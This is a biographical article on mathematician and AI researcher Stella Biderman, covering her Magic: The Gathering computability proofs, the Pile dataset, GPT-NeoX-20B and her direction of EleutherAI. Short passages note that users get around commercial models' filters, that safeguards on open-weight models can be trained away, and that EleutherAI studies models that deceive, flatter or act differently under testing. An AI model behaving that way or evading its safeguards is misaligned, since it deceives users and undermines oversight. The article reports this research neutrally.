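# Stella Biderman: from mathematics and government research to directing EleutherAI

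## What did Biderman study, and what did she do at Booz Allen Hamilton?

Stella Biderman is an American mathematician and AI researcher. She began her career at Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that works largely for US government agencies. She now directs EleutherAI, a nonprofit research institute that began as a volunteer group on a Discord chat server in July 2020 and incorporated in early 2023. EleutherAI's *Staff* page lists her as Executive Director.

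Most of her research concerns language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text that can write, answer questions and perform other tasks. The numbers a model learns in training are called its weights, or parameters, and anyone who has them can run, study and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not its makers publish the training data and code. EleutherAI calls a model open-source only if its code, data and documentation are also released. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, on a very large amount of text. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model when it produces an output, and alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend.

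### Mathematics, philosophy and algorithms

Biderman lists three degrees on her website: a B.S. in mathematics with honors and a B.A. in philosophy, both from the University of Chicago in 2016, and an M.S. in computer science from the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2022.

A graduate-level class on algorithms, the step-by-step procedures by which computers solve problems, drew Biderman to computer science. She enrolled as a sophomore at Chicago because she wanted more of a challenge than her two majors gave her. The class combined theoretical mathematics with applications in robotics and AI. "It felt like my whole life was coming together," she said in Georgia Tech's *Stella Biderman Builds Community Through OMSCS* (2019). She still preferred theory, and said in the same profile that she would rather work out how to build a model than build it, though she later trained many.

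Biderman entered OMSCS, Georgia Tech's online master's program in computer science, in 2017 while already working at Booz Allen, and finished five years later. Her job was moving from theoretical computer science towards applied AI, and she felt she knew too little about ordinary subjects such as databases and operating systems. She also worked as a teaching assistant for the program's course on AI for robotics and joined Lucy Labs, a digital lab that studies online education. The program also gave her a place to do research outside her job, which led to a theorem about a card game in April 2019.

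### Magic: The Gathering as a computer

Magic: The Gathering is a trading card game, usually for two players, who build their own decks from more than 20,000 different cards. Each card has its own rules text, and some cards change what other cards do. In *Magic: The Gathering Is Turing Complete* (2019), Churchill, Biderman and Herrick showed that these interactions can run any computer program.

The proof uses the Turing machine, Alan Turing's simple model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. Under a typical rule, when the machine is in a certain state and reads a certain symbol, it writes a new symbol, moves one cell left or right, and perhaps changes state. A universal Turing machine can imitate every other Turing machine if it starts with the right tape. A system is Turing complete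 if someone can build a universal machine inside it, because it can then perform any computation that any computer can, given unlimited time and memory.

Alex Churchill, an independent researcher in Cambridge, England, had pursued the idea of building a computer out of Magic cards for years. A 2012 design needed four players, and some of its cards had optional effects, so a player could wreck the computation by declining one. Churchill, Biderman and Austin Herrick, then at the University of Pennsylvania, rebuilt the machine for two players using only compulsory effects. They chose a compact universal machine designed by Yurii Rogozhin, with two states and 18 symbols.

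The tape consists of creature tokens, markers that stand for creatures in play. A token's creature type is the symbol, so an Aetherborn means the first symbol and a Sliver the eighteenth. A token's size marks its position on the tape, because Magic's rules don't track which cards are next to each other. A creature's size is two numbers, its power and its toughness. The 2/2 token is the cell under the head. A green 3/3 is the cell just to the left, and a green 4/4 is the one beyond it. White tokens mark the cells to the right in the same way.

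For the rule table, they used copies of Rotlung Reanimator, a card that creates a Zombie whenever a Cleric dies. Other cards let a player replace the creature types and colors in its text. One edited copy creates a white Sliver whenever an Aetherborn dies, which encodes the Turing machine rule "on reading symbol 1, write symbol 18 and move left." Thirty-six such cards, seven of them a close variant of Rotlung Reanimator, cover all 18 symbols in both of the machine's states.

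Suppose, then, that an Aetherborn is under the head. The players are Alice and Bob, and Alice does all the casting.

1. Alice casts Infest, which shrinks every creature by two until the end of the turn. The 2/2 Aetherborn dies, and the edited Reanimator creates a 2/2 white Sliver.
2. On her next turn she casts Cleansing Beam. It would damage every white creature, but another card converts the damage into growth, so each white creature gains two in size.
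3. She later casts Soul Snuffers, which takes one from every creature. White tokens have now grown by one overall and green tokens have shrunk by one.

The new Sliver is now a white 3/3 just to the right of the head, and the old green 3/3 is now the 2/2 under the head, so the head has in effect moved one cell to the left. To change state, the machine switches between two sets of Reanimators, only one of which counts as being in play when the head reads a cell. A step lasts four of Alice's turns if the state stays the same and three if it changes. Skipping the fourth turn brings the other set into play.

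Neither player makes any decisions during this process. One card forces Alice to cast the only card in her hand each turn, and another puts it on the bottom of her deck, so she casts the same few spells repeatedly in the same order. Other cards prevent attacks, stop Alice from using her only land, and make Bob skip his draws.

When the program halts, a Reanimator creates a blue creature, the one color Alice lacked. Her deck includes Coalition Victory, which wins the game for a player who controls a creature of every color and a land of every basic type. Another card already makes her land count as every type, so she wins. If the program never halts, the game repeats forever and is a draw under the rules.

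The proof relies on that link between winning and halting. Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. If an algorithm could determine the outcome of every Magic position, anyone could use it to solve Turing's problem by encoding a program in the cards. A win for Alice would mean that the program halts, and a draw would mean that it does not. So no algorithm can determine how every game of Magic will end, even when the players have no choices left. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable.

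The theorem doesn't affect most actual games, since a competent judge can see who is winning. If Alice is going to win, someone who plays on for long enough will find that out. But nobody has a method that can always recognize the games she will never win.

Researchers had asked for about a decade whether any game that people really play was undecidable. Earlier results concerned generalized versions of games, such as ones with invented levels or boards of unlimited size. Churchill and colleagues used the published cards and included a 60-card deck, legal in the Legacy tournament format, that could set up the whole machine on the first turn with the right draw. They conceded that a player might run out of table space or break the rules against slow play. Georgia Tech reported that the paper was the most tweeted that April on the preprint server that hosted it. Churchill and colleagues published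 the conference version in 2020, in the proceedings of a meeting called Fun with Algorithms. It lists both Georgia Tech and Booz Allen as Biderman's affiliations.

The 2019 paper conjectured that playing Magic well is much harder than predicting a game without choices. Biderman proved this on her own in *Magic: the Gathering is as Hard as Arithmetic* (2020). She delayed the start of the machine by *n* turns and let the players use those turns to choose whole numbers, which the cards write onto the tape. The machine then searches for a solution to an equation containing those numbers. Alice wants it to find one, and Bob wants it to fail. Alice therefore has a winning strategy only if a statement of this form is true: there is a number such that, whatever number Bob replies with, there is a further number, and so on (in symbols, ∃y₁ ∀y₂ ∃y₃ …, followed by the equation). Logicians rank problems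 by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in them, and the halting problem is near the bottom of that ranking. Magic allows any number of rounds, so the general question of whether a player has a winning strategy is above every finite level.

Magic was the only trading card game that Dalaklis and Fields (2026) knew to be Turing complete before they proved it for a second game in *Riftbound is Turing Complete*. Their machine can run its computation within a single turn, but it relies on a player following a prescribed strategy, whereas players have no choices in the Magic machine.

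### Research for government clients

Booz Allen sells consulting, analytics, engineering and cybersecurity, according to a company description on a University of Maryland site. The firm's website divides its government markets into national security (defense, intelligence and space) and civil agencies (in fields such as health, transportation and law enforcement). Agencies hire it for technical skills they lack or want more of.

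In Booz Allen's *Making AI Research Transparent and Accessible* (2023), Biderman recalled that she applied for data science jobs after leaving Chicago and joined the firm as a data scientist. She arrived in 2016 or 2017, between her graduation and her entry into the Georgia Tech program, but neither the company's account nor the university's gives the exact year. That job led to a place in a research group that gave agencies outside expertise in mathematics, statistics and model building. The group talked with government analysts about their missions and looked at the technology they might be using two to five years later.

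By 2019 her team was trying to predict how foreign powers might act in a conflict. Scholars of international relations have long approached such questions with game theory, listing the players, what each can do and how much each values every outcome, then working out what a sensible player would choose given that the others are choosing too. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of possible moves grows. Biderman's team brought in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually learns to favor the actions that score well. In a simulated conflict, such programs can play many rounds and find strategies that nobody has worked out by hand. The quality of their forecasts is limited by the quality of the simulation, especially its assumptions about what each government wants.

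There is no public account of how her team dealt with that difficulty. Georgia Tech's profile describes the method and general aim in a few sentences, and Booz Allen's describes the advisory work just as broadly. Neither names a client agency, country or conflict, or reports whether any prediction came true. Outsiders can judge her mathematics from the Magic papers but have no comparable way to judge her early government work. In the same period, DCFemTech, a Washington technology group, gave her one of its 2019 awards in the code category. Technical.ly, in *Here are the tech leaders being honored at the 2019 DCFemTech Awards* (2019), listed her under Booz Allen and counted 49 winners from 704 nominations.

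### The turn to language models

Biderman had been following language models in her free time when OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 could attempt a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. "It quickly became a big fascination of mine," she told Booz Allen. She argued to her managers that the technology would have a large impact, and they backed her. By 2023, most of her work for the firm was on language models and similar systems. The firm also let her spend working hours on research she had begun outside the company with the volunteers at EleutherAI, which she said very few employers would have allowed.

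Cost was a large part of her case for open research. She estimated that training a model often took hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, so most people who wanted to study one could not make their own. She wanted organizations that could afford the training to release the results. Models that staff could examine themselves were clearly useful to a firm that advises agencies on what a technology can and cannot do.

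Her title had also changed by May 2023, when Weights & Biases introduced her as "Lead Scientist - Mathematician" at Booz Allen in *Stella Biderman: How EleutherAI Trains and Releases LLMs*. Booz Allen's own article used "Lead Scientist" a month later. Neither gives the date of the promotion.

Her closest published collaborator at the firm is Edward Raff, a director of emerging AI who leads its machine learning research team, according to the author notes to their later book. In January 2022 they released *Fooling MOSS Detection with Pretrained Language Models*. MOSS is a program that universities use to detect plagiarism by comparing students' code. Biderman and Raff tested how a student might complete programming assignments with GPT-J, an open-weight model from EleutherAI, and found its work hard to detect. They also cataloged the model's mistakes and judged it too weak to get a student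 through a whole degree. They thought informed teachers could still respond by using exams and quizzes. Ten months later, ChatGPT brought the same problem to schools widely, and the paper's warning about detection has held up much better than its reassurance about the model's weakness.

Biderman wrote *How Large Language Models Work* with Raff and Drew Farris, who directs AI and machine learning research at Booz Allen. Manning published it in June 2025, and the credit line reads "for Booz Allen Hamilton". O'Reilly's online library lists only Farris as the author, but the publisher names all three. The 200-page book is for readers who know nothing about machine learning. It explains how a model turns a prompt into finished text and why models make errors, and covers ways to adapt and test them. Manning's biography of Biderman describes her as both a machine learning researcher at Booz Allen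 and the executive director of EleutherAI.

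## How did she join EleutherAI, and what did she do there as a volunteer?

EleutherAI began as an attempt to reproduce GPT-3, which OpenAI had not released. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI sold access to the model through a commercial service and licensed it exclusively to Microsoft. Paying customers could send it prompts but couldn't examine its weights or training text.

In mid-2020, Connor Leahy, a programmer who had earlier tried to build his own version of GPT-2, was chatting on someone else's Discord server when he saw a paper that made training a very large model look almost feasible for amateurs. He suggested trying it, mostly as a joke, and another member replied "this but unironically." On July 7 he, Leo Gao and Sid Black started a separate server called LibreAI, which they soon renamed EleutherAI after *eleutheria*, the ancient Greek word for liberty (EleutherAI, 2021). Leahy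 later told the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that promotes open-source software, that they became serious about the project partly because one group could pay for the training once and many others could then experiment cheaply. Biderman also made this argument for open research.

Biderman was not a founder. In the anniversary post, she said a friend introduced her to the group that summer, hoping its people and ideas would interest her. She called herself "a hacker in the original sense of the word," meaning someone who enjoys finding clever ways around the limits of a system. The description fits her earlier work helping to build a computer out of Magic cards. She liked that members didn't stop to ask who they were to attempt something. She gave no exact date for joining, but by the end of the year she was coordinating the group's first large project.

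### Unpaid research on a public server

In a workshop paper two years later, *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), Biderman and four other members described how the group worked. According to the paper, most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They were unpaid, and there was no formal membership. Anyone could join the server and read everything on it except a few private channels for administrators and moderators.

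A project usually began with one person's question and some small experiments. If others became interested, that person recruited volunteers, asked for a share of the group's donated computing and often opened a channel for the project. Google's TPU Research Cloud, which lends the company's AI chips to researchers, supplied the first computing. Members worked almost entirely in writing, so people in other time zones could read the day's discussion and add to it, and newcomers could search months of earlier decisions.

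Phang and colleagues thought this openness had unexpected benefits. Researchers elsewhere who had similar problems dropped in with advice. The server's joking tone made people more willing to share half-tested ideas and failed experiments, which formal papers tend to leave out. Some newcomers with little background in computer science were leading projects or contributing heavily within weeks. These are the members' own observations, and the paper has no survey of people who left or comparison with a laboratory that works in private. It is therefore stronger evidence that public research can succeed than that it has an advantage over private research.

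Some volunteers lost interest, delivered late or didn't deliver at all. Outsiders could take an idea from the server and publish it without credit, and a company with more computers could finish the experiment sooner. To show that they had found something first, members sometimes cited their own tweets, including a 2021 tweet by Biderman on rotary embeddings, a way of giving a model information about word order. Phang and colleagues accepted losing credit or priority as a consequence of working in the open. They were less sure about information that could help people do harm. The group could weigh the release of a finished model carefully, but it couldn't vet every remark in a public chat, and Phang and colleagues offer no stronger remedy than community norms.

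### The Pile

To train a model like GPT-3, the group needed a comparable collection of text, and OpenAI had not released its own. Most large models of the time were trained mainly on Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that contains a lot of junk. Earlier research suggested that models trained on more varied text performed better on unfamiliar subjects. The volunteers therefore spent months assembling their own collection, the Pile, which they published around New Year's Day 2021.

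The Pile contains 825 GiB of mostly English text from 22 sources. Filtered web pages make up 18 percent of the mix, biomedical papers 14 percent and a collection of books called Books3 12 percent. The rest includes computer code, court opinions, patents, philosophy papers, YouTube subtitles and emails that US investigators collected from the energy company Enron. The volunteers repeated sources they considered especially good, so Wikipedia appears three times in each pass through the data.

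In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) tested the collection by training three models of the same design, each with 1.3 billion parameters. They trained one on a 40 GB sample of the Pile, one on an equal amount of raw Common Crawl, and one on CC-100, a filtered version of Common Crawl. They then measured how many bits each model needed to encode a byte of new text, where fewer bits mean better prediction. On computer code, the Pile model needed 0.56 bits and the CC-100 model 1.65. The Pile model also did better on every other part of the Pile, although that test favors a model trained on similar text. On LAMBADA, an outside test of guessing the last word of a passage, it scored 50.1 percent, against 49.7 for the CC-100 model. Training on the Pile clearly broadened the range of text a model could predict well, but it brought almost no gain on that test of ordinary prose.

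Biderman is the second of twelve authors. Gao led the project, wrote its main code and ran the evaluations. Black wrote the code for training the test models. Biderman coordinated the work and led the data analysis, the documentation and the study of the project's wider effects. She also wrote the sections on authors' consent and copyright, subjects that builders of such datasets had mostly ignored.

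In her consent analysis, Biderman checked whether the public could get each source's text freely, whether the collection had complied with the host's terms of service, and whether the authors had agreed to such use. Where consent was unclear, she counted it as absent. Five sources failed on both terms and consent, including Books3, which came from a private file-sharing site, and the YouTube subtitles, which the group had collected itself. The volunteers kept all five, reasoning that most of this material was already circulating widely and that their use added little harm.

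The copyright section argued that the Pile was legal in the United States because it used the texts non-commercially and transformed them for a different purpose. It treated non-commercial use as fair almost by definition. That was too strong, because American courts weigh the purpose of a use alongside several other factors. The section did warn that distributing other people's text might be illegal even if training on it was not. This distinction mattered later, when Books3 and the subtitles drew the group into a copyright dispute.

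The volunteers generally described troubling material and left it in, so that users could decide what suited them. But they left out the US Congressional Record because it contained so much extreme racism, and dropped a site of erotic stories that they had already downloaded and processed. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022), published a year later, provides fuller documentation in a standard format that ethics researchers had proposed for datasets.

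An early version of EleutherAI's *Publications and Preprints* lists four papers. Biderman is an author of three: the Pile, a theoretical paper on narratives with Louis Castricato, and an audit of multilingual web data by more than 50 people.

### The CoreWeave agreement

The day after the Pile paper appeared, Biderman announced on the server that CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, would provide the GPUs to train a model as large as GPT-3. GPUs are the chips on which most AI training runs. Neither side would pay the other. In return for the GPUs, the group would thank the company "very loudly," publish the weights for anyone to use, and distill the model, which means training a smaller, cheaper-to-run model to imitate it.

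The volunteers had already planned to distill and publish, so on those terms the company was asking for little beyond publicity. It also had a commercial interest in the result, since a model that anyone could run would give people a reason to rent GPUs. Biderman wrote that CoreWeave was excited about open-source code and about breaking Microsoft's monopoly. Leahy later described a different bargain, in which the group helped CoreWeave test and debug its hardware, though both accounts can be true. Biderman spoke for the group in January 2021, but neither her announcement nor Leahy's account names who negotiated the deal.

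A worldwide GPU shortage then delayed the hardware for most of the year, and the group released smaller models it had trained on Google's chips. The two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, came out in March 2021. They had sat in storage for months because the volunteers regarded them as practice and didn't expect anyone to care. Black is the first of their five authors and Biderman the last. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, followed in June. Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki created it, and Biderman is not listed as an author, although she and Raff soon used it in their plagiarism study. She also co-wrote the paper on VQGAN-CLIP, a method for making pictures from written descriptions, with Katherine Crowson as first author and Raff as last.

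### GPT-NeoX-20B

CoreWeave's cluster was ready by the end of 2021, and the group used 96 of its GPUs to train GPT-NeoX-20B. The model has 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. Biderman had a much larger role in it than in the earlier models. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) lists Black as lead developer and Biderman as lead scientist and project manager. She helped build the training system, worked on the experiments and evaluations, and assessed the environmental impact with Eric Hallahan, the third lead author.

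The volunteers wanted to keep every checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, but they hadn't set aside enough storage. Someone had to move the files by hand, and when everyone forgot, the training run crashed. They had planned to stop after one pass through the Pile, roughly 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The model was still improving at that point, so they began a second pass and stopped in late January 2022 after about 400 billion tokens, according to a later history by EleutherAI. The settings in the technical paper, 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, come to roughly 470 billion tokens. Neither account explains the difference.

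EleutherAI (2022) put GPT-NeoX-20B's weights online on February 9 under a license that allows commercial use. To the group's knowledge, there was then no larger general-purpose model of its type that the public could download. Black and colleagues compared it on 32 tests with a 13-billion-parameter model from Facebook's researchers. GPT-NeoX-20B did better on 22, worse on four and about the same on six, though it had the advantage of being about 50% larger. It was especially weak on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible endings to short passages, and the group couldn't explain why.

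The volunteers also learned how fragile such scores are. On one multiple-choice exam, the usual method checks which letter, A to D, has the highest probability under the model. When the volunteers checked the full text of each answer instead, scores rose by about as much as they would have expected from a model 26 times larger. A bug in the code that combined pieces of the model had also lowered the scores in their first announcement. They corrected the figures for the paper, but people kept asking for months why the model had done so badly.

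Black and colleagues devoted much of the paper to defending the release. Companies said they withheld their models to prevent misuse, yet went on using the models themselves. Black and colleagues argued that rich companies and governments were far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm, and that outside researchers needed real access to study bias, hidden flaws and the inner workings of models. The second point is stronger, because researchers had already used earlier public models for such work. The first point doesn't settle whether a release adds to the harm, since many individuals may use a public model and nobody can take back the weights.

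The paper argued for releasing GPT-NeoX-20B specifically, rather than for openness in general. It held that the model would do little to advance the most powerful systems, and it advised other developers to judge each release on its circumstances. Leahy similarly told the Open Source Initiative that EleutherAI would not publish a model with wholly unprecedented abilities. Biderman shares responsibility for the argument as a lead author, but the paper's list of contributions credits the alignment discussion to Gao, Leahy and two others.

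By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B had fallen to a tie for sixth among the largest public models. The biggest of them matched GPT-3 in size, and the volunteers never trained a model that large.

### BigScience

One of those larger models was BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. BigScience, an international research workshop that the AI company Hugging Face coordinated, released it in July 2022. Hundreds of researchers contributed to BLOOM, which was not an EleutherAI project. BigScience published its results but did its daily work on an invitation-only chat service, whereas EleutherAI let outsiders watch its work.

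Biderman had taken part in BigScience research since at least 2021, when she and many others published a paper on training a model on a wide range of tasks with written instructions, so that it could attempt new tasks without examples. By mid-2022 she was heavily involved. EleutherAI was quiet by then, as several leading members, including founders, had left for other jobs and many who remained were working on projects elsewhere. Through BigScience she met Hailey Schoelkopf, Lintang Sutawika and Colin Raffel, who later became prominent contributors to EleutherAI's research.

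## How did she become executive director, and what is her role now?

EleutherAI lost many of its leaders in 2022. Connor Leahy and Sid Black, two of the three founders, left to start Conjecture, an alignment research organization that launched in March. Leo Gao, the third, joined OpenAI to work on alignment, and Ben Wang, one of the two creators of GPT-J, went there to research language models. Louis Castricato, Biderman's co-author on the narratives paper, set up CarperAI, a lab that trained models on human preferences. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, hired most of the members who had worked on turning text into pictures.

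In a later history, EleutherAI called April to July of that year its "identity crisis". Members sometimes wondered whether the group was finished. Each departure made the next more likely, because people wanted to work where the activity was. The group led very little research in those months apart from writing up VQGAN-CLIP.

According to the history, the lack of pay was to blame. Leahy had found that volunteers won't do boring work, and Biderman eventually came to a similar view. EleutherAI was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to use those skills for free. Most of those who left took paid jobs, which supports this explanation. But salaries might not have kept Leahy, who also wanted colleagues who would keep potentially dangerous findings private, which was hard to do on a public chat server.

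### Rebuilding the group

Biderman had job offers from language model companies too. She didn't think it would be right to stop working on open-source AI, so she stayed and spent the summer of 2022 quietly planning a nonprofit research institute.

She thought the most urgent problem was that too little research was happening on the Discord server. People had come there to talk to researchers and watch them work, and many who never joined a project valued that access. With the researchers busy elsewhere, newcomers had much less reason to visit. Before the institute existed, she began moving work back into public channels, including a new one for Pythia, a set of models built for studying how training changes a model. She also persuaded Aran Komatsuzaki, the other creator of GPT-J, to run a project on the server about a type of language model called T5, and Katherine Crowson to run one there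 on image generation.

Meanwhile, she helped current and former contributors find funding so they could treat EleutherAI as a part-time job. Stability AI, which had hired away the group's image researchers, provided what EleutherAI called critical support.

By early 2023, nearly a dozen people were working on interpretability papers. One was Nora Belrose, who now heads the institute's interpretability team. She became involved after a friend described the research in the channel on how models change during training. Her story fits Biderman's theory, but the money arrived at about the same time as the public projects, and nobody can say how much each contributed to the recovery.

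### The nonprofit and its backers

EleutherAI announced the institute at the start of March 2023. EleutherAI explained that most contributors could not keep doing advanced research on top of a forty-hour job, and that more than twenty regular contributors were now doing research full time. Leahy and Black formally stepped down as leaders in the same post, and Leahy wrote that he was handing "full control and responsibility" to trusted friends.

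Biderman had been coordinating the nonprofit's creation, according to The NonProfit Times. She became executive director and head of research, with Curtis Huebner as head of alignment and Shivanshu Purohit as head of engineering, according to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*. Leahy joined the board of directors with Colin Raffel of the University of North Carolina, a collaborator Biderman had met through BigScience. The NonProfit Times wrote that Leahy joined a "board of advisers", which would normally have less authority, but the institute's own announcement used the word "directors".

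The backers included Stability AI, Hugging Face, the design software company Canva, the cloud computing company Lambda and former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman. TechCrunch named them in its report on the launch, which the Lebanese broadcaster LBCI reprinted as *Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva back new AI research nonprofit* (2023). The Decoder also listed CoreWeave, which had supplied the GPUs for GPT-NeoX-20B. Neither outlet gave amounts. Biderman told TechCrunch that discussions about a nonprofit began after Hugging Face approached the group. She called forming a nonprofit "a no-brainer" given the group's focus on research and open source, and said a formal organization could hire full-time staff and take on longer projects.

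TechCrunch asked whether commercial backers might influence the research. Stability AI and Hugging Face had raised substantial venture capital, and at least one study had found that donations were correlated with whether nonprofits commented on proposed government rules. Biderman replied, "We don't develop models at the behest of commercial entities." She argued that several sponsors made the institute more independent, and that relying on a single technology company would be a much bigger problem.

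Her answer deals well with the danger that one donor might threaten to leave, but less well with interests the donors share. Hugging Face hosts openly released models, and CoreWeave and Lambda rent out the chips used to run them, so all three benefit when more models are public. EleutherAI had favored openness long before it took their money, so any influence in that direction is hard to detect. TechCrunch also wondered whether the institute could keep raising enough money to survive, and pointed to OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and later adopted a profit-making structure to pay for its research.

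### From training models to studying them

EleutherAI described the arrival of larger public models from other organizations as a passing of the torch that let its members do the research they had wanted such models for. They planned to study interpretability, alignment and how models learn during training.

Cost also pushed them in the same direction. The group had shelved its plan for a model the size of GPT-3 for technical and financial reasons, according to a TechCrunch story that LBCI reprinted. Even if the group had raised the money, by late 2022 its model would only have matched one the public could already download.

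The institute continued to train models, but for a different purpose. Biderman told TechCrunch that it would probably keep working on language models similar in design to ChatGPT, while putting more resources into ethics, interpretability and alignment. Pythia's largest models are smaller than GPT-NeoX-20B, and they are useful to researchers because of the checkpoints and training records published with them.

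### Two employers

Biderman ran the new institute while still working at Booz Allen, which let her do some of the research on company time. The two jobs covered much of the same subject matter, and Booz Allen publicized her role at the institute in a June 2023 article, presenting it as something the company supported.

It is unclear whether she still works for the firm. Manning's undated biography of her lists both jobs. Her book for the firm came out in June 2025, but authors often finish a book and its author biographies months before publication. The Mozilla Foundation's author page, which accompanies a paper from January 2025, gives only her EleutherAI title. EleutherAI's current staff page also gives only that title, but it doesn't list outside jobs for anyone.

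Affiliations on research papers are weak evidence too. Phang and colleagues listed her under EleutherAI alone in October 2022, when she was certainly also at Booz Allen, so a recent paper without the firm's name would not show that she had left. The firm's last dated statement that she worked there is the June 2023 article.

### The statement to the Senate

In the second half of 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, invited executives, researchers and advocates to a series of closed meetings on AI called the AI Insight Forum. Biderman took part as EleutherAI's director. In her written statement, *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, she asked for more public computing, for openness about how developers build and test models, and for clear copyright law.

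Biderman argued for public computing by comparing the United States with other countries. She wrote that no American university had trained a language model with 20 billion parameters or more, while five academic institutions in France, China and the United Arab Emirates had. At conferences she met French and Chinese doctoral students doing work that their American peers "would not dream of". The students credited their governments' spending on computers. EleutherAI had access to the US government's largest supercomputer, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, under a grant it shared with the Canadian institute Mila and the German nonprofit LAION. She said it was the only major grant on the machine for advancing AI. She wanted the Department of Energy to sponsor more such research and Congress to fund the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing for researchers.

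One of her comparisons was less convincing. She said several countries had caught up with the United States. Her evidence was that only the smallest of the world's five largest public models was American, but that count left out the private models of companies such as OpenAI and Google. It showed that American companies were keeping their largest models private, which was her complaint, but not that their foreign rivals had caught up.

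She had a better example of how secrecy hinders research. Google announced Minerva, a language model for mathematics, in June 2022 but never let mathematicians use it. Google and several academics then built Baldur, a system for writing formal proofs, on top of Minerva, but the academics lost access when the project ended. After Biderman told a National Academies workshop that EleutherAI and others were reproducing Minerva, a dozen academics came up to thank her. The group had just released its first mathematics models when she wrote to Schumer.

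Biderman argued that keeping a model closed hides its dangers instead of removing them. Users could easily get around the filters on commercial models, and companies regularly suspended researchers who tested the limits. With an EleutherAI model, anyone could search the training data to see whether their own writing was in it, or check whether an answer was new or memorized. Publishing the test code would also help, since different papers sometimes gave different scores for the same model on the same test. She also warned against commercial "AI detectors", because nobody knew how to detect AI-written text reliably.

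The main objection is that weak filters on closed models don't make open-weight models safer. A company that keeps its model closed can repair a filter, watch for abuse and close accounts, but once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can remove its safeguards with a little extra training. Governments could also require companies to give independent researchers access without requiring the companies to publish anything. Biderman partly answered this second point in her statement, since she distrusted audits by outsiders the companies had approved. She didn't answer the point about removing safeguards, a problem she later worked on in the study *Deep Ignorance*.

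She told the senators that if they remembered one thing, it should be the need for clarity on copyright. She said that every month she spoke to another organization that wanted to publish more about its work but feared the legal consequences. EleutherAI had a stake in this because it had distributed the Pile, which contained copyrighted books. Clear rules could also forbid the access to training data that she wanted to protect. She asked that any new law preserve that access for researchers and auditors as well as for companies.

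### The institute in late 2026

Of the three people who took charge in 2023, only Biderman is still on the staff page. EleutherAI has 15 full- and part-time employees, who work with about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. The 2023 announcement gave a higher number, twenty-odd full-time researchers, but that was a count of contributors and may have included people the institute did not pay.

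Belrose's interpretability team also handles safety research, and there is no longer a separate head of alignment. Quentin Anthony is head of high-performance computing, which means running training and experiments across many chips at once. Anthony also belongs to a language team that also builds datasets and testing tools. Aviya Skowron, the head of policy and ethics, covers data licensing and the institute's dealings with policymakers. Biderman has an assistant, Celia Ashbaugh, and no longer has the second title of head of research.

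The institute groups its work under open-source AI, science and safety. The open-source work includes the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text. The safety work includes designing protections for open-weight models that still hold after further training, and studying models that deceive or flatter their users or behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

It also runs programs for outsiders. The Summer of Open AI Research is an annual program in which participants do research with mentors. The EvalEval Coalition, which EleutherAI founded with Hugging Face and the University of Edinburgh, works on better ways to test AI systems. Biderman posted about it on EleutherAI's blog in June 2025. The most recent of these programs to appear on the institute's site is the Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator, a joint project with FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit.

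The Discord server is still public, with little distinction between employees and volunteers. But it is less open to beginners than in the early years. EleutherAI now asks people who come to learn about AI research to mainly observe.

The institute's home page reports more than 200 papers and 100 million model downloads but doesn't name current funders. This makes it hard to judge how much the institute's finances have changed since 2023, or whether it still has the varied sponsorship that Biderman described to TechCrunch.

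### The 2026 interview

Biderman discussed safety and open models on *The Information Bottleneck*, a podcast by the AI researchers Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Allen Roush. A web page of quotations, *Stella Biderman on The Information Bottleneck, EleutherAI, Open Source, AI Safety* (2026), dates the interview to August 2026. The page reproduces single sentences without the hosts' questions, so it shows her conclusions better than her full reasoning.

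She boasted that EleutherAI was still a nonprofit, which she called "vanishingly rare". She said she had long expected faster progress in AI than most people did, and its recent speed had surprised even her. She thought that if the only goal were to make the world as safe as possible, nobody should be developing frontier models, the most capable AI models, "just full stop". She also said the way to a safer world was to make AI systems less agentic, or less able to pursue goals by acting on their own.

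Those remarks are compatible with her years of giving models away. The GPT-NeoX-20B paper argued that the release would do little to advance the most powerful systems. Someone can want those systems to stop advancing and still want the public to have access to much less powerful models.

On cybersecurity, she saw no reason to believe that wide access to AI would help attackers more than defenders in the long run. She said giving defenders these tools had, on average, made the world more secure. The argument is plausible for software because its owner can use the same tool as an attacker to find a flaw, then fix it for everyone.

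Wide access could help defenders eventually but still cause a great deal of damage first. An attacker can use a flaw the day a model finds it, while a defender has to write a repair and then wait for hospitals, small firms and others to install it, which some never will. Biderman limited her claim to cybersecurity. It would be much harder to make for biological weapons, because a software update can't protect people from them. Her two positions also conflict somewhat, since an AI system that can search for flaws and repair them without supervision is more useful to defenders than one that can only give advice.

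## What research has she done as director, and with whom?

The institute's first big research release under Biderman was the Pythia models. She had been working on them for nearly a year when EleutherAI released a preliminary version in December 2022. Her later work has mostly been about how people test models and choose their training text.

### Pythia

Researchers can't tell from a finished model when it learned something or which training text was responsible. If they have its checkpoints, they can test them in order and find roughly when an ability appeared. If they also know which text the model was trained on between two checkpoints, they can look for the cause there.

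No public family of models allowed this across a wide range of sizes. Some of Facebook's OPT models came with only two checkpoints, and some BLOOM models with eight. EleutherAI's earlier models had more, but EleutherAI had trained them on slightly different text in different orders.

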